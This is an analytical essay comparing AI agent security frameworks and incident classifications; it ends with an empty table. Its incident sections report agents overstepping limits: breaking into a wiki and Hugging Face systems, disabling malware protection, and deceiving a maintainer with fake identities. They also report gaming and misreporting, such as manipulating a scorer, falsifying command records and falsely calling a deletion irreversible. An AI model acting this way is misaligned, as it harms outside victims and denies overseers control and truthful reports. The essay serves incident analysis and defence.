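The researchers first wrote a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters. They then prompted a generative model to identify ways an adversary might exploit each part, which produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the initial review, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, badly described or out of scope. The final taxonomy has 193 main items, many of which bundle several threats. One item groups six ways an approval screen can hide what an agent's tools are about to do, so a score of 2 on it doesn't show which of the six the framework helps with.

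This is a sensible way to look for threats that nobody has reported yet, but it doesn't produce a list of known ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the items are plausible attack routes and "do not necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities". Some are clearly real, such as prompt injection through a web page. But the percentage gives the same weight to a threat that agents face every day as to one that may never happen.

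The prompts also biased the list against older frameworks. They required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, so NIST's 48.7% is its coverage of a list meant to exclude threats that its publications had already covered.

Overall coverage also depends on category size. Injection, the family that includes OWASP's top-ranked risk for LLM applications, has seven items, so perfect advice on it would add at most 3.6 percentage points to a framework's coverage. The three weakest categories, non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation, have 34 items each and together make up 53% of the list.

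Each of the 16 frameworks was scored against 193 threats, giving 3,088 scores. Nguyen and colleagues describe their threat modelling at length but don't report who assigned the scores or whether a second person would have agreed. This matters most for close results. OWASP leads the CDAO toolkit by 126 threats to 120, so lowering six of OWASP's borderline 2s to 1s would produce a tie. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) guidelines cover 12 threats, and no plausible rescoring would bring them close to either.

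### Does any framework cover most of a category?

Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that no framework covers more than half of any single category. That can't be right if OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, because a framework that covered at most half of every category would cover at most half of the total.

Their category scores confirm the error. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, for a total of 41 points. The minimum score of 1 per threat accounts for 19 of those points. The other 22 must come from covered threats, which can add at most 2 each, so at least 11 of the 19 threats must count as covered.

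The analysis section instead claims that no category's average across all 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, which the study treats as the point where a majority of frameworks give meaningful coverage. This is probably what the abstract was meant to say. But a majority can cover a threat at a lower average. If nine frameworks score 2 and seven score 1, the average is only 1.56. Memory poisoning, the best-covered category, averages 1.578, so the published averages can't show whether most frameworks cover most of it. The percentages for individual frameworks are a better source to cite than the sentence in the abstract.

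### Other lists, other percentages

A framework's coverage figure can change greatly depending on whether indirect guidance counts. Suppose a framework has direct mitigations for two of ten threats, indirect guidance for four, and nothing useful on the other four. Its coverage is 20% if only direct mitigations count and 60% if indirect guidance counts too.

| Choice | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
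| Count direct and indirect guidance | 6 of 10 threats | 60% |
| Count direct mitigations only | 2 of 10 threats | 20% |
| Count both, after adding ten threats of which two have indirect guidance | 8 of 20 threats | 40% |
| Count both, after dividing one covered threat into five | 10 of 14 threats | 71% |
| Count direct mitigations only, weighted by incidents, when those two threats cause 70 of 100 incidents | 70 of 100 incidents | 70% |

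Every row uses the same framework. A regulator would probably learn most from the last row, but none of the researchers discussed here, including Nguyen and colleagues, weighted their threats by recorded incidents.

Published figures vary as widely. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares how well 12 defences cover threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. It puts OWASP's coverage at only 17%, and no defence exceeds 34%. The OWASP guidance in that comparison may not be the same five documents, and the threats are certainly different. The unit of counting also matters, because OWASP has at least some coverage in four of the seven threat categories, or 57%. Zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request wherever it comes from, has some coverage in all seven categories, but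 its overall coverage is just 30%.

Data leakage between servers is the least defended category in that study, and Nguyen and colleagues also gave data leakage a low score. This agreement between two different threat lists is better evidence of a weakness than either percentage alone.

In December 2025, Chang and colleagues at Cisco used a coarser scale, rating existing frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions before proposing their own. They faulted both ATLAS and the OWASP lists for limited attention to the AI lifecycle, to agents, and to the links between attacks and harmful content. OWASP got a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for three dimensions (lifecycle, supply chain, and multi-agent systems and tools), and a "no" for the other three. Its coverage is 57% if "partial" counts and 14% if it doesn't.

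Cisco's own framework got seven yeses, which was close to guaranteed because most of the dimensions match its design principles. Some of the criticism is still fair. The OWASP lists, for example, have little about attacks through images or audio, and ten entries can't cover everything. The "partial" rating for multi-agent systems and tools is harder to accept for OWASP's list for agents, which has entries on tool misuse and communication between agents. But that list came out in the same month as Cisco's report, and Chang and colleagues gave all of OWASP's work a single rating.

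Chang and colleagues also gave ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, while Nguyen and colleagues ranked it first of 16 frameworks on trust exploitation between agents, with an average score of 2.09. The results probably differ because Nguyen and colleagues gave credit for general techniques, such as impersonation, that an attacker could also use against agents, while Chang and colleagues seem to have looked for a framework designed for agents. A buyer who saw only one of these results would get a misleading picture of ATLAS.

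*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts research papers instead of framework entries, placing 116 papers on a grid of seven agent-system layers and four time spans. The time spans range from attacks that work immediately to attacks that build up over many sessions or lie dormant in a model's weights. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. These three are the more serious gaps, because the attacks are known and a framework has no published defence to refer readers to. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks in the two slowest time spans, so a finding about one of these attacks may have no standard success rate to preserve in translation.

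Chu did all the coding alone and does not claim that any cell count is more precise than plus or minus one. A cell counted as empty may therefore contain a paper, in which case it is not a gap. The broader finding is more robust. Only 6.3% of the classifications fell where the three highest layers meet the two slowest time spans, and this share stayed below 9% when Chu varied the coding.

Coverage can also be measured the other way, by counting how many of a framework's categories a set of tests covers. The test suite in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) represents 11 of 25 OWASP categories and partly covers three more. A category counts as represented if the suite includes at least one kind of attack from it. Several of the missing categories involve things that monitoring an operating system can't reveal, such as how a model was trained or how a person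 reads its output. Like the coverage scores in vendors' red-team reports, the 11-of-25 figure doesn't measure safety.

### Gap claims expire

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published an analysis that identified six gaps in ATLAS. The analysis used MITRE's counts for the October 2025 release, which were 15 tactics and 66 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, dates a release with 16 tactics and 84 techniques to November 2025 and another update to February 2026. The counts were therefore at least two releases old when the analysis appeared. Gray Swan's *Atlas map*, a vendor's coverage map from February 2026, also uses an older version, with 14 tactics.

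The six gaps include tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool that agents will load, and attacks through MCP. The tool poisoning gap had at least partly closed before the analysis came out. ATLAS added a technique called "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" in February 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, an online reference page that takes its version numbers mainly from Vectra AI. The MCP gap seems to have lasted longer, since Arpashree's 2026 post for the security vendor Akto, *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI*, still describes one. But an analyst could file a poisoned MCP tool under the new technique, so whether the gap remains depends partly on the threshold for how specific an entry has to be.

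Nguyen and colleagues' figure for ATLAS is also out of date. They scored the spring 2025 release, which had 14 tactics, and published almost a year later. Their averages imply that this release covered at most 13 of the 68 threats under data leakage and non-determinism. In October 2025 MITRE added techniques for collecting data through agents, including one for sending it out through an agent's tools. MITRE's official data file for July 2026, *ATLAS* (2026), also has a tactic for lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one system to the next. It describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. Some of the 68 threats, and ATLAS as a whole, would probably score higher today.

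A claim that a framework doesn't cover a threat should therefore, like a mapping, include the framework release it refers to, and anyone who relies on the claim should check the current release first.

New attacks can also open gaps that earlier counts could not have found. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and mapped the attack patterns to ATLAS. According to the reference page, the investigation led to seven new techniques. A coverage study from January would have missed any that were in neither its threat list nor ATLAS. The same page now lists links between ATLAS and all ten categories in OWASP's list for agents, including Rogue Agents, even though every ATLAS technique still assumes an adversary.

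## Where do failures without an attacker go?

An agent can delete a company's database or deceive a stranger without anyone having attacked it. One argument holds that security taxonomies are bound to lose such failures:

1. Security taxonomies classify failures by what an adversary does.
2. Some of the harm that agents cause involves no adversary.
3. That harm therefore has no natural entry in a security taxonomy.

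Good evidence shows that agents can cause harm without an adversary. The claim that security taxonomies have no place for such failures is true of MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but only partly true of the OWASP lists. Since late 2025, OWASP, Cisco and three US agencies have each written a category that could include them. These categories have different boundaries, so a failure's label still depends on which one the analyst uses.

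### Do the taxonomies assume an attacker?

MITRE ATLAS covers only failures with an attacker by design, since all its tactics and techniques describe an adversary's actions. If an analyst files an accidental deletion under one of them, a later reader would reasonably infer that there was an intruder and might spend days looking for one.

NIST's draft SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), also assumes an attacker. It classifies attacks by type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An agent that goes wrong on its own would leave every field about the attacker empty. The 2025 edition covered evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse attacks on generative AI, according to NIST, and all of these need someone to carry them out. The new draft adds an index of attacks on agents. NIST is taking comments until 18 December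 2026, so the final version may differ.

A taxonomy of attacks can reasonably leave out accidents. As Chang and colleagues point out, NIST stated in the earlier edition that its terms were not meant to be exhaustive. The loss occurs when a company uses such a taxonomy as its complete list of agent risks.

Only some entries in the OWASP lists assume an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-leader of the list for agents, briefly defines each entry. Its definitions of goal hijack, memory poisoning and human-agent trust exploitation describe actions by attackers or adversaries. Cascading failures are the clearest exception, because they can start with "a single fault or malicious event". In the example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down systems that were working normally. The false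 alarm could result from the agent's own error or from an attacker's actions.

OWASP's older list for LLM applications also has entries that can apply without an attacker. Misinformation covers false but credible output. Excessive agency also qualifies, because an agent with too many permissions can do damage when an honest user words a request badly.

In 2024, before OWASP's list for agents existed, the security company Trend Micro observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that matches neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. In the same series of articles, it divided rogue AI into malicious, subverted and accidental kinds, and traced the accidental kind to human error or the limits of the technology. None of the later categories follows quite the same division.

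### Do agents cause harm without an attacker?

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents for two weeks in a live laboratory environment. They built the agents with OpenClaw, the open-source software that MITRE later investigated, and ran them on either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and a largely unrestricted command shell. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and were encouraged to try to break them. The paper reports eleven case studies of failure and five cases in which the agents mostly withstood the researchers' attempts. It gives no failure rates because the study was designed to show that certain failures can happen.

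Most of the eleven cases had an adversary. In one, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and got the agent to delete its own memory and configuration files. Existing entries for identity abuse fit that case reasonably well. Three other cases come closer to harm without an attacker.

In the first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. After the agent revealed that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, and the researcher approved. The agent then wiped its local email program, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The researcher was running a test, but an anxious customer could have made the same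 requests in good faith.

Another case involved four attempts to trap agents in endless loops. In one, the agent checked its files for about three minutes and then stopped. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), roughly the length of a short novel, so the cost was small. Another agent, asked to watch a file, started two background programs with no end condition and announced "Setup Complete!" That request contained no malicious instruction for a filter to catch.

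The third case involved no hostile request. An agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects, including the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues blame interference by the Chinese company that provides the model, which is plausible, although the error message doesn't confirm it. Neither ATLAS nor the OWASP lists have an obvious entry for an agent that fails, without explanation, to finish a legitimate task because of its provider's policies, and it is debatable whether a security framework should.

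The study is weaker evidence that agents act on their own initiative. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this passivity. Shapira and colleagues mainly show that an agent can do disproportionate damage while trying to satisfy an ordinary request.

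#### Agents that turned to hacking

The user had no hostile intent either in a test that the security company Irregular describes in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*. Agents built on publicly available models did routine jobs in the simulated network of an invented company. A user asked for the name of the company's next chief executive, which appeared only in a document the agents weren't allowed to read. The research agent reported the restriction to the agent in charge, which demanded that it try again. The research agent then found a weakness in the company's internal wiki, used it to gain administrator access and fetched the document.

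Neither agent's instructions mentioned security, and nobody had injected anything. But the operator had told the agent in charge not to take no for an answer and to have its subordinates work around obstacles creatively. Irregular considers such prompts normal practice. They still make the operator partly responsible, much as a manager would be if an employee given the same instructions committed a burglary the manager hadn't ordered.

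A second test did start with an attacker, who asked an agent managing a backup server to download a file containing malware. Security software blocked the download. The agent usually gave up then, but in some runs it persisted, and in one it disabled the protection and completed the download. The attacker had asked only for a download, and the agent's operator had said only that downloads were urgent and must succeed. An analyst who filed the event only as an attack would miss the agent's decision to disable the protection.

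Irregular distinguishes an agent that an attacker uses to get into a company from an agent that itself becomes the threat. It names four things that seem to contribute to the second: unrestricted tools, prompts that stress urgency or initiative, obstacles such as "access denied" messages, and agents that push each other to continue. An operator could change all of these without knowing anything about an attacker. The tests are good evidence that the behaviour can occur with ordinary-looking prompts, but they used an artificial network, and the published examples don't establish how common the behaviour is in real companies.

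#### The UK institute's incident

The most serious evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of whether agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of the model developers' safeguards. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents turned to real people and organisations.

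One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, and left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

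AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The published figures imply the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% rate applies only to an unusual test with safeguards off, and AISI doesn't know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It shouldn't be treated as the chance that Mythos 5 misbehaves, also because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and the runs weren't independent, as some agents reused what others had left behind. In some runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the permitted scope. The error doesn't fully explain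 the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the information they needed.

Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, another factor that the law firm Pinsent Masons notes from AISI's technical report. AISI had previously thought such instructions unnecessary for models trained to behave well. It is also still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Neither point involves an attacker. The operator set a hacking task on a simulated network, and agents pursued it outside that network.

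### Can the agent itself be the attacker?

To the people affected, the UK incident was an attack. Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The maintainer who received the malicious code could describe the events in ATLAS fairly easily by treating the agent as the adversary. The agent also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, which is indirect prompt injection.

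This is a good reply to the claim that such harm has no entry. An attack taxonomy can describe what the agent did to others, but it has no entry for why the agent did it when nobody had asked it to.

Whether this matters depends on the reader. The maintainer needs to review suspicious contributions carefully, whether they come from a criminal or from an agent that has strayed from a test. AISI needs to know why its agents behaved as they did. It plans tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. A label for malicious code contributions would lead readers to the maintainer's defences but to none of AISI's planned changes.

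Irregular's wiki test is similar. With an ATLAS label for the weakness the agent exploited, the company would know to repair the wiki, which is useful because a human intruder could exploit the same flaw. But the company would still have two agents whose instructions encourage them to look for other flaws.

### The new categories

When Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced ASI10, Rogue Agents, their short description didn't require an attacker. But in his slides, Sotiropoulos defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious" agents that deviate from their intended goals, and he lists both repeated injections and behavioural drift as causes. PointGuard AI, a vendor, explains in its guide *OWASP ASI10* that the entry concerns how an agent acts once it has begun to diverge, and that prompt injection or a tampered component may have started the divergence.

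ASI10 gives failures without an attacker a category, but doesn't record that there was no attacker. The security company Aikido's examples of ASI10 include an agent that keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. The first needs a defence against outside instructions, while the second may only need its permission to delete backups removed. A developer who reads in Snyk's *Rogue agents* that these are "malicious or compromised AI agents" might also not think to file an ordinary malfunction under ASI10.

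Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which announced the second version of the company's taxonomy in 2026, draws the line more sharply. Cisco's new category, Agentic Autonomy Failures, covers agents that diverge "without an identifiable external instruction". It has three techniques:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool that has nothing to do with its task.
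- **Goal drift:** the agent changes course by adding unauthorised work, substituting another goal or gradually abandoning its own limits.
- **Reward hacking:** the agent pursues the appearance of success, for example by manipulating the measure of its performance.

Cisco files the failure under Goal Hijacking instead if a user, an attacker, a tool's output or a poisoned document supplies the agent's new direction. Cisco says it separates the two kinds of failure because they call for different controls. It has also written detailed specifications, with examples on both sides of each boundary, so that a model can classify an agent's whole course of action consistently. It treats an agent that briefly strays and corrects itself differently from one that a user has to stop.

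The word "identifiable" makes an incident's category depend on the quality of the evidence. Suppose an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in March, and the agent acts on it in May. A company that kept its March records can find the instruction and classify the incident as a hijacking, while one that deleted them may find nothing and classify it as goal drift. A rising count of autonomy failures could therefore mean that agents are getting less reliable or that companies are keeping worse records.

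#### What is a control incident?

The US agencies' category covers incidents rather than attack methods. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

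Including implicit limits matters for cases like the UK incident. AISI hadn't specifically forbidden its agents to deceive strangers, but a test on a simulated network implies that real people are out of bounds. If only written rules counted, an operator could avoid control incidents by writing fewer rules.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. According to the definition's first footnote, actions caused by a hostile prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model therefore count as instructed and are not the primary cause of a control incident. The operator of a hijacked agent has certainly lost control of it, but the agent is still following someone's instruction. Its failure is obeying the wrong party, which established security work on untrusted input already addresses.

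An event can still include some actions that an attacker directed and others that the attacker did not. On a close reading of Irregular's backup test, the attacker directed the download but not the disabling of the security software, so the same event could be both an attack and a control incident.

In the second footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA compare the new term, "control incident", with NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. The new term covers what an AI system does, while the older one covers what happens to a system or to information. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation could also cause a control incident with no security breach.

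The existing definition doesn't require an attacker either. It covers events that endanger the integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, as well as violations of security policy, so an accidental deletion by an agent could qualify. Although attack taxonomies assume an attacker, not all security practice does. NIST also lists updating its incident response guidelines, including the document that contains this definition, as an area for future work.

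The agencies also define near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If an agent tried to delete a production database and failed only because it lacked permission, that would probably qualify. Neither attack success rates nor lists of known harm would include it.

The definition lacks a common severity scale, which the agencies left for future work, so organisations must decide for themselves what makes an action "significant". The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to organisations that deploy these agents, but a small firm with an email agent isn't the main audience.

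#### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ most clearly when the request comes from an innocent outsider. The agencies ask whether the operator or an adversary directed the action, while Cisco asks whether any outside instruction did. The table applies the published definitions to three situations.

| What set the agent off | OWASP | Cisco | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
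| An attacker's hidden instruction | ASI01, possibly also ASI10 | Goal Hijacking | Instructed, so not the primary cause of a control incident |
| An innocent outsider's request | Excessive agency or ASI10 | Goal Hijacking | Uninstructed, so a control incident if it is significant and breaches the operator's limits |
| No identifiable instruction | Excessive agency or ASI10 | Agentic Autonomy Failures | Control incident, under the same conditions |

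The email wipe in *Agents of Chaos* counts as instructed if the researcher is considered an adversary, but as uninstructed if the researcher is considered an innocent outsider, even though the researcher had approved it. The agencies probably had training and evaluation in mind, where strangers seldom send requests to the agent. This problem will arise much more often with an agent that answers public email.

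The names cause further confusion. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes control incidents as "rogue AI agent incidents", but OWASP's Rogue Agents category includes agents that an attacker has compromised. Someone who builds a crosswalk by matching names could link the two and reintroduce the attacks that the agencies had excluded.

### Which label fits the Replit deletion?

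In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database. OWASP uses the incident as an example of Rogue Agents, while Cisco uses it as an example of excessive agency.

Their accounts emphasise different facts. Cisco, which doesn't name Replit, says the deletion happened during an explicit code freeze, after the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco chose excessive agency because the agent overstepped its authority and disregarded the freeze, although nobody had attacked it. Sotiropoulos describes an agent that invented a maintenance task, deleted the database and gave misleading responses instead of reporting what it had done. That account stresses the self-direction and concealment that ASI10 describes.

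The facts could even change Cisco's own classification. If the agent really invented a maintenance task, it added unauthorised work, which Cisco lists under goal drift. The label then depends on whether the analyst gives more weight to the new task or the broken freeze.

OWASP and Cisco also define "excessive agency" differently. OWASP treats it mainly as a fault in how someone set up the agent, while Cisco treats it as something the agent does. Both definitions could cover an agent that deletes a production database it had permission to delete but was told not to touch. An investigator using OWASP's definition would ask who granted the permission, while one using Cisco's would ask why the agent ignored the order.

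The deletion would probably also have counted as a control incident had the term existed then. Neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, and it broke an explicit limit. This classification leaves open whether the agent was rogue or merely had too much access, which may be an advantage while the facts are disputed.

The labels lead to different remedies. For rogue agents, Aikido recommends strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches. Deleting a database can take a single command, so a monitor or kill switch might react only once the data was gone. Cisco's suggested controls for autonomy failures include limiting agents to the tools they need and requiring human approval for consequential actions. An agent without permission to delete production data couldn't have deleted it, whatever task it had invented. Excessive agency is therefore the more useful label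 for preventing the deletion.

It does less about the false report. A customer who believed that the data was beyond recovery might have given up on restoring it. OWASP's description is useful here because it includes concealment, which is a reason not to rely on the agent's account of its own actions. The remedy is an independent check of what happened, which Cisco also recommends. Under Cisco's approach, a verified rollback that fully restores the data can remove the label for the harmful outcome, but the breach of authority stays in the audit record.

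The two organisations' full advice overlaps a good deal. Sotiropoulos also recommends narrow tool permissions and approval for individual actions, alongside monitoring for unusual behaviour, so a company that reads either set of guidance could end up with much the same controls. But if it receives only "ASI10" in a spreadsheet, it might buy a monitoring product and still leave the agent with permission to delete the database.

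## How would each framework classify the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to pass a test, and no human directed the break-in. The event is hard for the frameworks to classify because it was both an intrusion at Hugging Face and cheating by OpenAI's agents.

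### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. It had also switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

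Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents talked on an improvised message board inside a service that was supposed to supply them with software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

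Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers. Instead they went to Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used software to tag the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

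Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also stored files in an account belonging to a customer of an unnamed company, and took over an application that another customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet. Later that month agents did get online, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the package service offline, and staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it.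 They rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI's own report, because Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact their text. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

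### The victim's label and the developer's label

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) compared the event to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, and said the company had told law enforcement. OpenAI had itself reduced the safeguards on the model involved, but Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions.

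For Hugging Face, "outside attacker" was still the correct label, because the intruder had no authorisation to enter its systems. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, and would have needed to do the same whether the intruder was a criminal gang or a badly contained test.

The same label would have misdirected OpenAI, which had to find out why its agents had left the test and why nobody had stopped them. "Reward hacking" or "control incident" is more useful for that purpose.

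Finding out who was responsible mattered more to lawyers than to engineers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

The length of the incident depends on whether it is measured from Hugging Face's side or OpenAI's. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that the whole campaign the company reconstructed lasted about four and a half. For OpenAI, the relevant history goes back at least to May.

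An incident database therefore needs both labels and a link between them. If it lists the 16 July disclosure as an attack and OpenAI's 21 July announcement as a loss of control without linking them, it will count one event twice. Replacing the attack label with the loss-of-control label will leave no record that a break-in happened.

The companies also couldn't have learned from labels that they were investigating the same event. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies connected the two investigations through these details, which a compliance table normally leaves out.

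### How each framework would classify the steps

Cisco appears to be the only framework owner that has published a classification of this incident. The other classifications below are based on the frameworks' published definitions and the facts of the incident, and the owners might classify it differently.

| Step | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
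| Agents exchange messages through the package service | Excessive agency | ASI02, ASI10 | No close fit |
| Agents leave the test environment | Excessive agency | ASI10 | Privilege escalation, defence evasion |
| Agents use credentials that other people had exposed | No close fit | ASI03 | Credential access |
| Agents run code at Hugging Face and copy private data | Excessive agency, loosely | ASI10 | Initial access, execution, lateral movement, exfiltration |
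| Agents falsify records of their own commands | No close fit | ASI10 | Defence evasion |

**The OWASP LLM list.** Excessive agency is the nearest category, but it covers only part of the event. It fits OpenAI's decision to give many agents a shared credential and enough budget to run for days. However, the category mainly concerns permissions that someone has granted, and these agents acquired most of their access themselves. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity advises companies to "contain what a fooled agent can reach". That advice would have helped here, even though nobody had fooled the agents.

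In the OWASP agentic list, ASI10 (Rogue Agents) describes the event as a whole fairly well, since the agents were misaligned and concealed some of what they did, though only on a small scale. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised what a command did to deceive the scorer.

ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, would be a bad label for the message board. It concerns forged messages, and the obvious remedy for forgery is to verify who sent each message, but OpenAI needed the agents to have no channel at all. The agents started verifying senders themselves after one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July. At least 19 agents published keys for verifying signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. This authentication made the group more reliable.

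**MITRE ATLAS.** ATLAS suits Hugging Face's side of the event if the analyst treats the agents as the adversary. Cisco's *Securing your AI installs using AI Defense* (2025) lists most of the tactics in the table, and a case study could put them in order, but it would miss the motive. The agents wanted clues about a scorer, while an investigator who saw only stolen credentials and private data might look for someone planning to sell them.

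The incident touches all four functions of the **NIST AI RMF**. OpenAI could record the danger to outsiders under Map, tests of its containment under Measure, its monitoring and response under Manage, and who may stop a test under Govern. The missed warnings fit better in this framework than in a list of attacks. But OpenAI could truthfully have reported in June that it monitored its tests. Its monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the failure lay in what people decided after an alert.

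Cisco classified the incident as both Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency, since the agents tried to influence the scorer and went beyond the test's boundary. Both belong to a new category in its taxonomy, Agentic Autonomy Failures. Cisco's product page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, still describes the taxonomy as organised by attacker objective and attack technique, so a reader might not expect it to cover a case without a human attacker.

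The intrusion fits the US agencies' definition of a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and that broke OpenAI's limits. The label didn't exist in July. In May, NIST and its AI centre were still "sketching the problem space", in the words of the subtitle of *AI Incident Management*, a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026).

The definition is especially useful for classifying the warning signs. It doesn't require harm to an outsider, so the agents' takeover of the package service in late June would probably have been a control incident by itself. The failed attempt of 8 May looks like a near-miss. If OpenAI had been using the definition, it would have recorded at least one incident before any agent reached Hugging Face, although it might still have resumed the tests.

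The next table shows which facts a reader could recover from the labels alone.

| Framework and label | Who chose it | Test gaming | Coordination among agents | Warning signs | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
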